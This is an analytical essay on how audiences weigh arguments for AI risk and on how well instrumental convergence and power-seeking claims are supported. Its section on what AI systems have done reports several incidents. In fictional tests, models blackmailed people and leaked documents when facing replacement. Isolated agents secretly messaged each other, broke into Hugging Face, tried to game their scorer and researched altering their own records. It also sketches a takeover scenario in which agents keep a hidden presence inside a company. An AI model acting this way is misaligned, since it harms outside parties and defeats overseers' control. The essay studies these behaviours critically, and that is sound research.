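A set of arguments may persuade an audience much more or much less than it should. Daniel Kokotajlo (2023), in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, reposted tweets by Ronny Fernandez, who claimed that people judge a claim by the average strength of the arguments for it, rather than by adding them up or going by the best one.

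Suppose a listener would score three arguments 8, 2 and 2 out of 10. The set scores 12 if the listener adds the scores, 8 if they go by the best argument, and 4 if they average. A speaker who has already made the strong argument and then makes the two weak ones gains 4 points if the listener adds and loses 4 if the listener averages.

Fernandez, with AI risk in mind, thought that fifty passable arguments impress most people less than one very good one, though they shouldn't. He also worried that if a complicated thesis became a social movement, the movement's average argument would get much worse and its opponents would soon look like the reasonable side, even if the best arguments for the thesis were very good. He called this a real drawback of popularising worries about AI, but not a decisive one. He then guessed instead that people probably go by the worst argument, or by the best if they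 like the speaker.

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked readers whether the claim was true. It matched his own conversations. When people asked why he expected advanced AI soon, he would list his reasons, starting with the most important. As soon as he said something dubious, they would seize on it, and if he couldn't persuade them on that point, they rejected the whole set. He often felt he should have stopped after two reasons. Even friendly and curious people reacted this way, so he doubted that bias fully explained it.

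### When averaging makes sense

Fernandez thought averaging was a fairly reasonable habit in some situations. A very bad argument suggests that the speaker can't tell good arguments from bad ones, so their best argument is more likely to have a hidden flaw. It also suggests that they want to persuade by any means.

For example, suppose half of all speakers are careful and half are careless. Both kinds have a 50% chance of finding a strong-sounding argument for a true claim. For a false claim, a careful speaker has a 5% chance of finding one, and a careless speaker, who misses flaws, has a 40% chance. Careful speakers add a feeble argument 10% of the time and careless speakers 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. A listener who initially gives the claim a 10% chance should raise that to 33% after hearing only the strong-sounding argument, but to just 13% if the speaker adds a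 feeble one. The feeble argument lowers the estimate only because it suggests that the speaker is careless, and so more likely to have missed a flaw in the strong-sounding one.

This reasoning applies only when the listener can't fully check the strong argument, because someone who can verify every step doesn't need to know how competent the speaker is. A commenter on *Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series* made the related point that someone who gives three good examples out of three deserves more trust than someone who gives three good ones out of five, but that refuting a bad example still doesn't justify dismissing the good ones.

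Several people who replied to Kokotajlo doubted that people really average arguments. riceissa suggested that people add up arguments but stop listening once the total seems too implausible. People may also reply to the sketchiest argument because they have the most to say about it, while privately accepting the strongest. Kokotajlo thought this made sense, but that in at least some conversations people had reached their final view by averaging. Another commenter, Garrett Baker, said he asks what the world would have to be like for these arguments to be the ones that reach him, rather than averaging them or picking the best. Zach Stein-Perlman found Kokotajlo's claim largely true, but didn't think weak arguments put off someone already convinced by a strong one.

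A commenter called DirectedEvolution proposed treating the strength of a set of arguments as a weighted mixture of the strength of its best argument, the sum of the arguments' strengths and their average. Researchers would then have to measure the weights.

### Mixing weak arguments with a strong one

Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), ran four experiments in German that come close to doing so. Participants read a made-up post or news article in favour of a proposal, then rated the proposal on a five-point scale. They saw either a strong argument alone or the same argument after three or four weak ones, at random. For the swimming pool proposal, the strong argument was that a new heating system would cut pollution and energy use, and the weak ones included removing scratches from the tiles.

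| Proposal and extra arguments | People compared | Rating with strong argument alone | Rating with extra arguments | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre, weak | 100 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
| Railway line, weak | 115 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| Swimming pool, weak | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| Health check, weak | 87 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
| Health check, moderate | 81 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.54 |

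Obermaier and Koch attribute the exception, the cultural centre, to the strength of its "weak" arguments. Participants rated these between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for the strong one. They rated the railway's weak arguments between 2.5 and 3.2. The health check experiment tested this explanation directly. Moderate arguments, which students had rated above 3 beforehand, made the proposal more popular, while clearly weak ones, such as a free video about cholesterol, made it less popular.

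The drops are not large. For the railway, the three weak arguments alone produced an average rating of 2.70, so a simple average over all four arguments would have been about 2.96. The actual rating was 3.47, so the weak arguments removed only about a quarter of the strong one's advantage. A mixture like DirectedEvolution's would fit this better than pure averaging. Obermaier and Koch also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only. In a two-tailed test, a difference as large as the railway's would occur by chance about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold.

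The weak arguments always came before the strong one, and Obermaier and Koch accept that another order might give different results. They also chose unfamiliar topics that mattered little to participants, and didn't investigate what participants were thinking. But an earlier study had also found that weak arguments made strong ones less persuasive, and *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages* (Friedrich and Smith, 1998) followed it up with two more studies of how this happens.

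These arguments also differ from arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. Each argument for renovating the pool is about a benefit, and benefits add up. A pool with better heating and unscratched tiles is better than one with better heating alone, so people who liked the fuller plan less were probably making a mistake, unless they inferred something about the cost or the speaker. An argument about AI is a reason to believe something, and a bad one can be a good reason to trust the person who offers it less.

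Obermaier and Koch advise people to mention their strong and moderate arguments and leave out clearly weak ones. This may work for one speaker, but if everyone does it, listeners lose a way to recognise careless speakers. In the example with careful and careless speakers, a strong-sounding argument on its own would then raise the listener's probability from 10% to 20% instead of 33%.

### How closely people pay attention

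In 1984, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo published the best-known experiment on the number of arguments. According to Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!*, undergraduates read an editorial for a campus policy with either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The experimenters also varied the students' involvement, roughly how much the issue mattered to them. Students with low involvement found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Those with high involvement read more carefully, so nine arguments persuaded them more than three when the arguments were strong, but less when they were weak.

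*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites the experiment in support of the idea that people learn to associate length with strength, because strong messages tend to be longer, and rely on this rule of thumb when they read inattentively. If this is right, a list of ten reasons to fear AI should impress people who skim it, while people who study it should respond to the quality of the reasons.

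Other experiments fit the pattern less well. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) gave people either two or six arguments. Six persuaded more than two only among readers who expected to discuss the topic later. The number made no difference to readers who expected to discuss something else, but a likeable author persuaded them more. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality. The experimenters raised some students' involvement by letting them vote on their final examination questions, but neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect. The weak-argument experiments on pools and railways also fit the rule of thumb poorly, since their readers had little at stake and yet longer lists usually did worse.

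According to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, researchers have rarely replicated the classic study. The university's project will repeat it twice exactly and twice approximately, then combine the results. The project began in June 2026 and should end in 2029.

Replications of a related finding show that these effects can be fragile. The original study found that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* lists a replication with 2,365 participants. They found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, but the difference was about the same whether or not they enjoyed thinking. A later team changed the procedure and got the original result, and *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that the result appeared again with 1,219 people at nine sites.

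People's opinion of the speaker may affect their judgment as much as their attention does. When Catapano asked 249 people whether a high or low number of arguments would be more persuasive, 59% chose the high number. She and her colleagues then tested this with endorsements of cold-brew coffee and reviews of a restaurant. Participants who saw nine or ten arguments or reviews from one person, instead of one or three, thought the person was more expert but also more biased. These two impressions roughly cancelled out, and the extra arguments were little or no more persuasive. In the largest experiment, with 969 participants, both impressions were already stronger with two reviews than with one.

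Most of those participants expected one review per customer, so a second exceeded the norm, although on average they said it would take about three to seem like too many. People may expect far more reasons in an essay about the end of humanity than in a restaurant review. The journal version, *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), attributes the loss to the audience's sense that the speaker is trying to persuade them. It adds that many arguments can clearly help when the audience values expertise most, and clearly hurt when it cares more that the speaker isn't trying to persuade.

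### Polls on arguments about AI

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wondered whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail to convince the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were the ones that AI Impacts lists. The eleventh, a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

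In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points) for the ten real arguments, a small change given that the average was about 24% and the median 11%. The rise may be partly due to chance. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a gap at least that big would occur about 7% of the time even if the two directions were equally likely.

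The control argument ranked third from last at raising people's estimates but suspiciously high, at third best, on the compellingness rating. Grace and Young took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested more simply that the control is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and participants may have rated it as that.

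The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Readers pointed out that it mentions experts who put the probability of extinction at about 5%, which could lower the estimates of anyone who started higher. The most effective arguments were about human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or excessive speed, followed by arguments about hostile new agents. But if the main round divided its 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, too few to rank the arguments reliably.

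In the first round of polling, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it, and 12 didn't change it. Grace and Young attribute this to the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, which left them out. This is plausible, but they compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people within one. The counterarguments also came after the arguments, and one commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection.

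Grace and Young call the polls small and "scrappy", and say they did no careful analysis or error checking. The answer format also affected people's estimates. People gave lower estimates with buttons that showed ranges, perhaps because the buttons made answers like "under 1%" seem more acceptable. With a slider, they changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

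A whole case presented by someone who defends it seems to move people more. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average risk estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. But the event had no comparison group, attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares co-wrote the paper.

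Neither the event nor the polls tested whether people add or average arguments, because nobody varied the number of arguments each person heard. In the polls, the move from 24% to 25.3% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. If ten such arguments added up as independent evidence, someone who read them all would go from 24% to about 39%. If people average, the same reader would end up near 25%. An experiment that randomly gave people one, three or all ten arguments could show whether they add or average, but it would need a control group that answered twice without reading anything.

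## How well supported instrumental convergence is

Arguments for AI catastrophe that depend on instrumental convergence can be no stronger, even combined, than the case for instrumental convergence itself. Some versions of the premise are much stronger than others, and an argument that defends a weak version but relies on a strong one will look better supported than it is.

The idea comes mainly from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. In 2008 Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that AI systems with almost any goals would want to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. He argued that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Later writers often group these means under the term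 "power".

### Useful, worth pursuing, worth a takeover

Bostrom moves in one sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, treats these as two claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a stronger claim about how far the agent will go. Under plain names, the claims are:

- *Usefulness*: certain means, such as money or staying switched on, would help agents achieve most goals.
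- *Pursuit*: a wide range of capable agents would probably pursue those means.
- *Takeover*: a wide range of capable agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humans would permanently lose control.

Something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the wealth and might fail anyway. Thorstad uses a similar example to show that an agent can pursue something useful without trying to take over. He wants his monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

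An argument for AI catastrophe by this path needs something close to the takeover claim, because an AI system that seeks a bigger computing budget through the proper channels satisfies the pursuit claim and threatens nobody. But Thorstad's wording is slightly stronger than the argument needs, because it covers most possible agents. The argument needs only the premise that at least one actual AI system with a real chance of overpowering humanity would try to do so. Claims about most possible agents are one way to support that premise.

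### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known formal support is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best plan for its rewards. They define its power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged across the rewards it might have.

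Suppose the agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with three states, in any of which it can stay for good. It cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a state in the room gets it in the other 18, so three-quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown. The general theorem is that if one choice leads to everything another choice offers, after some relabelling of the states, then at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

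The theorem assumes a perfect planner, which no real system is. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that similar results hold for many other ways of deciding, as long as changing some setting can point the agent at different outcomes. For example, an agent that picks at random among plans that are good enough still tends to keep its options open. Applying these results to trained systems requires another assumption. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Training might instead leave a system with habits that happened to earn reward.

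Even with these assumptions, the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for this. He also thinks the shutdown result belongs at a later stage of the case for catastrophe. It helps explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system already trying to take over, but it does not show that a system would try.

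His most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can explore but never leave. If Dreamland has 30 states in the example above, it contains the highest reward in 30 cases out of 33 (91%). The counting argument that implied an agent would avoid shutdown now implies that it will enter Dreamland and stay there. Either this gives designers an easy way to make AI safe, or a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, in which case counting states was also a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

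A defender can answer that we should count outcomes as distinct only if the agent values them differently, and that a powerful agent can bring about more of these than one that is switched off. This preserves the intuition, but it makes the result depend on what the agent values, which the counting was supposed to avoid.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that facts about most reassignments of an agent's values are little evidence about the actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would make him a robber, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made that swap very unlikely. Listing more crimes he could have committed would increase the number of bad reassignments without making him more dangerous. He expects a superintelligent system trained on reasonably good data to be similar. His opponents think training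 controls a system's goals much more loosely than upbringing controls a person's, and no theorem about reassignments can settle who is right.

### Agents with random goals

Gallow grants the assumption that most favours instrumental convergence, which is that we should treat the desires of a superintelligent agent, Sia, as a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that we expect no outcome to please her more than any other, and that knowing how she feels about one outcome doesn't help us predict how she feels about the others. He then asks what she would choose.

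If she faces a single decision between two options, each is equally likely to suit her better, whatever the options are. So if she must either accept shutdown or refuse it, and nothing else follows, the chance that she refuses is 50%. With more options or later decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

- She is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. In one of his illustrations with three acts, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%.
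- In many decisions she is more likely than not to keep her present desires. In his simplest case, changing them would lead to one possible outcome and keeping them would let her choose between two others. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the three, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- She is more likely to make choices that allow further choices. Offered ten prizes one at a time, she takes the first only if she likes it best of all ten, which has a 10% chance.

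None of these biases directly favors survival or resources. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time she survives. If the game lasts up to ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with Russian roulette. If Sia is equally likely to settle on each plan, she will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. Similarly, a future without people might give her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false" but contains some grains of truth.

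*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends more of the instrumental convergence thesis. In its model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results, including results it can only make probable to some degree. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more than 50% likely to choose it. If the position extends the possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some loss or risk to get there. Staying switched on usually counts as a gain in power under this definition, because the agent can still choose to do nothing.

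Gallow and Tarsney differ about survival mainly because they let the agent care about different things. Tarsney treats "switched off" and "switched on but idle" as nearly the same future, so the agent loses nothing by staying on. Gallow lets the agent care about the difference, so some of its possible desires favour being off. For an AI system that cares only about results in the outside world, Tarsney's assumption seems more accurate. But developers can try to train a system to accept shutdown for its own sake, and if they succeed, it will have the kind of preference Gallow allows for.

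Tarsney also proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict such an agent's choices in every case, because which situation gives the agent more power can depend on its goals. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and a choice between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates one will choose the first position, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that likes only one will choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of a good result instead of 11%.

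This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything suits almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is very informative about a superhuman system that could realistically take control, but much less so about one with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life. He adds that several agents can have absolute power at once. If four friends are ordering pizza and each would happily go along with any suggestion, all four have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

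His result is the best theoretical support for expecting takeover, but it applies only to a system with near-absolute power within reach, goals that conflict with ours, and no strong aversion to seizing power. He does not argue that real systems will have such goals, and says it isn't clear that aligning them will be hard.

Other philosophers have attacked narrower parts of the thesis. Nate Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that neither of two standard accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal supports a dangerous version of the thesis. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. A commenter on the LessWrong post about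 the paper replied that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, as people roughly do. If so, they would resist changes to their goals whether or not rationality required it. The reply seems right about the risk, but it depends on a guess about how people will build AI, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to rely on reasoning alone.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still builds on Bostrom's statement of the thesis despite the criticism. It treats people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to the system, whatever its goals are. The paper cites Gallow's objections and notes that even he finds biases toward keeping desires and keeping choices open.

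### What AI systems have done

Thorstad also considers informal arguments that training will produce badly misaligned systems. There are plenty of small examples, such as an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But Thorstad thinks these failures come from simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

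Models have behaved worse in experiments where they had more at stake. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional firms, with access to the firm's email. When a model learned that the firm planned to replace it, or that the firm's plans conflicted with its assigned goal, it sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked documents. This looks like the self-preservation Bostrom described, but Anthropic had designed the situations so that the model had few other options. Language models also learn from human text, which is full of threatened characters who behave this way. If the models were imitating those characters, the experiment is poor evidence that agents would do the same whatever their goals. The behavior would still matter for the risk, because the systems people are building learn from such text.

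In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could break into software. The test was not a staged scenario about survival, and some of its tasks were accidentally impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

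The agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other motives for joining, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining login credentials and shared infrastructure. The pursuit claim is that agents will seek information, access and resources, and these agents sought them without anybody suggesting it.

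The incident also weakens Thorstad's reply about moral understanding, because agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. A model can explain why something is wrong and still do it in pursuit of a score. But at least one agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report.

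The 700 agents should not count as 700 separate observations, because nearly all the activity came from one internal model, which the investigators describe as highly persistent, and the agents were reading one another's messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

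Several agents volunteered for experiments that meant ending their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. This contradicts the prediction that each agent will protect its own survival, but it fits a broader version of the thesis. If the agents had come to care about the group's success, ending a run could be a good way to achieve it.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company.

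One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is almost exactly the pursuit claim. It is an alternative only to the idea that the agents wanted power for its own sake, which neither Omohundro nor Bostrom needed to assume.

The evidence for takeover is thinner. Greenblatt reports that the agents researched ways to alter their own records but seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, and that they mainly aimed their efforts at the scorer. They took great risks for a test result, but there is no sign in the report that they wanted control over humans. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second-hand summary of METR's work from earlier in the year, no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking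 in systems in use, and hostile behaviour in toy scenarios seemed to come from artificial incentives.

An incident like this supports the pursuit claim more strongly than it supports takeover. Suppose it had an 80% chance of happening by now if the pursuit claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a probability of 60% to 86%. The ratio for takeover is lower because the incident could also easily happen in a world where future systems cheat on tests but never try to overpower anybody. It might have a 50% chance in that world and an 80% chance in a world where takeover happens, and a ratio of 1.6 raises a probability of 20% only to 29%.

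### How much credence to give it

The claim that the same instrumental goals are useful for most final goals deserves a probability above 95%. Exceptions such as an agent whose only goal is to shut itself down don't refute it, because it only covers most goals. For the claim that agents will actually pursue those instrumental goals, a probability from about 70% to 95% seems defensible. The Hugging Face agents are a striking example of such pursuit, but nearly all of them ran on one model. A system with a modest, short task may also have no use for extra resources. Gallow points out that an agent fetching a quart of milk would only delay the milk by stopping to develop technology.

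There is far more room for disagreement about takeover. Suppose that people have built a system with a real chance of overpowering humanity. Whether it tries to take over depends on whether its goals reach far enough that control over humans would help, whether it cares too little about humans staying in control to hold back, and whether it judges an attempt worth the risk. A sceptic might give these 40%, 25% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it, which gives 4% overall. Someone who expects training to go badly might give 90%, 85% and 90%, which gives 69%. So a reader could defend almost any probability from about 5% to 70%.

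Two earlier estimates fall inside this range. Carlsmith's figures imply a 26% chance that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, if people can build such systems and have strong incentives to. The superforecasters' figures imply about 15%. Neither is an estimate of quite the same thing as the range, because a system could do that much damage without trying to gain control, or people could stop its attempt to gain control early.

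The Hugging Face attack is mostly evidence about whether systems hold back at limits they understand, and it should raise a sceptic's 25%. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system's goals would outlast its task. To find that out, researchers would have to learn what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. METR is urging AI companies to investigate those questions after serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

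## Which arguments for AI catastrophe rest on instrumental convergence

The takeover claim is very uncertain, so it matters how many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on it. Richard Ngo's six arguments from 2019 and the ten that Grace and Young published for AI Impacts in 2024 are good lists to check, because Ngo presented his as distinct and AI Impacts warned that its own might overlap.

An argument needs instrumental convergence if it works only if AI systems would seek power over people as a means to their goals. This is different from needing AI systems to have misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what people want. A system whose only goal is to write the letter Q as often as possible has a goal nobody intended, but it becomes dangerous only if it also seeks more paper, more money and protection from anyone who might switch it off.

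### Ngo's six arguments

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo ordered his arguments roughly from the most specific to the most general:

1. *Maximisers are dangerous.* A superintelligent system will behave as if it is maximising some quantity. Nobody can write down human values precisely, so it will maximise something else and seize control to do so, improving too quickly for people to correct it.
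2. *The target loading problem.* Even if people knew exactly what they wanted a system to do, they don't know how to build one that really tries to do it.
3. *The prosaic alignment problem.* People build AGI without any new understanding of intelligence, and AI systems soon run the most important companies and earn most of the money. Competitors overtake anyone who slows down for safety, and eventually nobody can correct the differences between the systems' values and ours.
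4. *The human safety problem.* No human could hold absolute power for very long and still produce a good future, so an AI system that faithfully carries out a kind person's values isn't enough.
5. *Misuse and vulnerabilities.* People use obedient AI systems to invent weapons or keep a dictatorship in power, or trust them with huge projects in which a software bug is disastrous.
6. *Large impacts.* AGI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to influence how. The weak version compares it to the industrial revolution. In the strong version, humans become the second most intelligent species and lose control of their future.

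Ngo mentions instrumental convergence only in the maximiser argument, but two others also depend on it. The first is that we may fail to give a system the right goal, which does little harm if the system has no interest in control. Ngo's example is that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and people want many other things instead. This shows how a system could end up with the wrong goal, but not what it would do to achieve it. The second is that a more intelligent species could take over our future, which it would do only if it wanted something that requires control. The prosaic argument depends on the premise least, because AI systems could earn most of the money by doing what companies ask.

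Arguments are distinct in Ngo's sense if a person can believe one without the others, but distinct arguments may not be independent. For example, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano doubt that AI will improve in a sudden jump. A reader who agrees with them can reject the maximiser argument as Ngo states it and still accept the target loading problem, so the two are distinct. But a reader who becomes convinced that AI systems wouldn't seek power would have to reject both.

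Ngo saw some of this at the time, writing that most of his list grew out of the maximiser argument, especially target loading and prosaic alignment. He also complained that people were unclear about which assumptions the arguments shared. In a later note, he considered the maximiser, target loading and prosaic arguments and the strong version of large impacts to be facets of one core argument, which he called the "second species" argument. He also no longer considered the human safety problem an AI safety problem.

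That leaves the second species argument, misuse, and the weak version of large impacts. If a reader gave each of the original six arguments a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied them, a probability of 10% would rise to 88%. With the remaining three, it would rise to 47%. The weak version of large impacts is also more a reason to pay attention to AI than a reason to expect catastrophe, and Ngo credits Ben Garfinkel with the point that it supports safety work only if people can improve AI's long-term effects. With only the other two arguments, the probability would rise to 31%.

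The remaining arguments can also overlap in other ways. Wei Dai thought that misuse and the human safety problem were both aspects of the problem that humans aren't safe agents. Ngo answered that misuse concerns careless or malicious people in the near future, whom a strong enough world government might restrain. The human safety problem, he said, is that nobody knows of any government that would work well in the very long run.

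### The ten arguments from AI Impacts

The marks in this table are judgments about the ten arguments as summarised in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*.

| Argument | Instrumental convergence | Much greater AI capability | Misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Yes: the systems must seek control to achieve their goals | Yes: they must be able to overpower people | Yes: this is one of the premises |
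| Second species | Yes, though unstated: an abler species dominates only if it competes for control | Yes: this is the main premise | Yes, though unstated: the species must want things that people don't |
| Loss of control through inferiority | No: people hand over the decisions | Yes: otherwise people would keep the decisions | Partly: they make the loss worse, but people can lose control without them |
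| Loss of control through speed | No: nobody has to want control | Partly: AI must speed events up, but need not outwit people | No: events can outrun people even if every system is obedient |
| Human non-alignment | No: people seek the power | Partly: AI must greatly strengthen its users | No: the AI does what its users want |
| Catastrophic tools | No: people use the tools or have accidents with them | Partly: AI must be very good at research | No: an obedient system is enough |
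| Powerful black boxes | Perhaps: harm may stay small unless the system resists correction | Yes: a weak system can't do enough damage | Partly: the behaviour must be unwanted, but need not come from a goal |
| Multi-agent dynamics | No: competition produces the result | Partly: AI must make competition fiercer | No: everyone involved can mean well |
| Large impacts | No: the argument includes no mechanism | Partly: AI must change the world a great deal | No: the argument includes no mechanism |
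| Expert opinion | Indirectly: some experts probably rely on it | Indirectly, for the same reason | Indirectly, for the same reason |

Only two of the ten arguments clearly need instrumental convergence, whereas nearly all need AI to become considerably more capable, though in different ways and to different degrees. If AI systems turned out to be very bad at long-term planning, the argument from competent agents would be much weaker, but someone could still use them to design a virus. A general halt in progress would weaken every argument on the list.

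The two arguments that need instrumental convergence are probably the best known, and both depend heavily on it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* uses it in two places. It helps explain why small differences between AI goals and human goals would lead to intense conflict, since most goals give a system reasons to seek knowledge and power. It also helps explain why a system would destroy humanity, since people who oppose its goals are obstacles. A good objection to instrumental convergence would weaken both steps.

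The second species argument relies on instrumental convergence less explicitly, because its numbered steps are only about ability. In AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, the missing step about what AI systems want appears in the quotations. Ngo makes the danger conditional on AI systems not wanting to obey us. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. The usual reason to expect AI systems and people to want the same thing is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals would all want control.

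An AI researcher who answered all ten arguments in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* challenged this missing step. The researcher said that natural selection gave humans a drive to survive and dominate, and that the AI systems we create need not have one. A defender would reply that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system such a drive. If that reply fails, the comparison between humans and a second species becomes much weaker.

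#### Handing over control

The same researcher called loss of control through inferiority largely a rehash of the second species argument. The two overlap, but in the inferiority argument people give control away. A commenter on the essay described how this might happen in a company, even if no AI system wanted power. The board insists that the chief executive use an AI assistant. When she overrules the assistant and turns out to be wrong, shareholders trust the assistant more. Companies that keep their human decision makers do worse, so they hand their decisions to AI too.

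AI Impacts describes a second version, in which AI systems make the decisions because they want to and people are too weak to stop them. That version needs something like instrumental convergence. The first might too, because the loss of control would have to be permanent to end in catastrophe. It could become permanent because anyone who took decisions back would lose out to competitors, or because AI systems refused to return them. AI Impacts also points out that people could track how trustworthy AI systems are and make them compete for customers, which would help as long as people could still judge the results.

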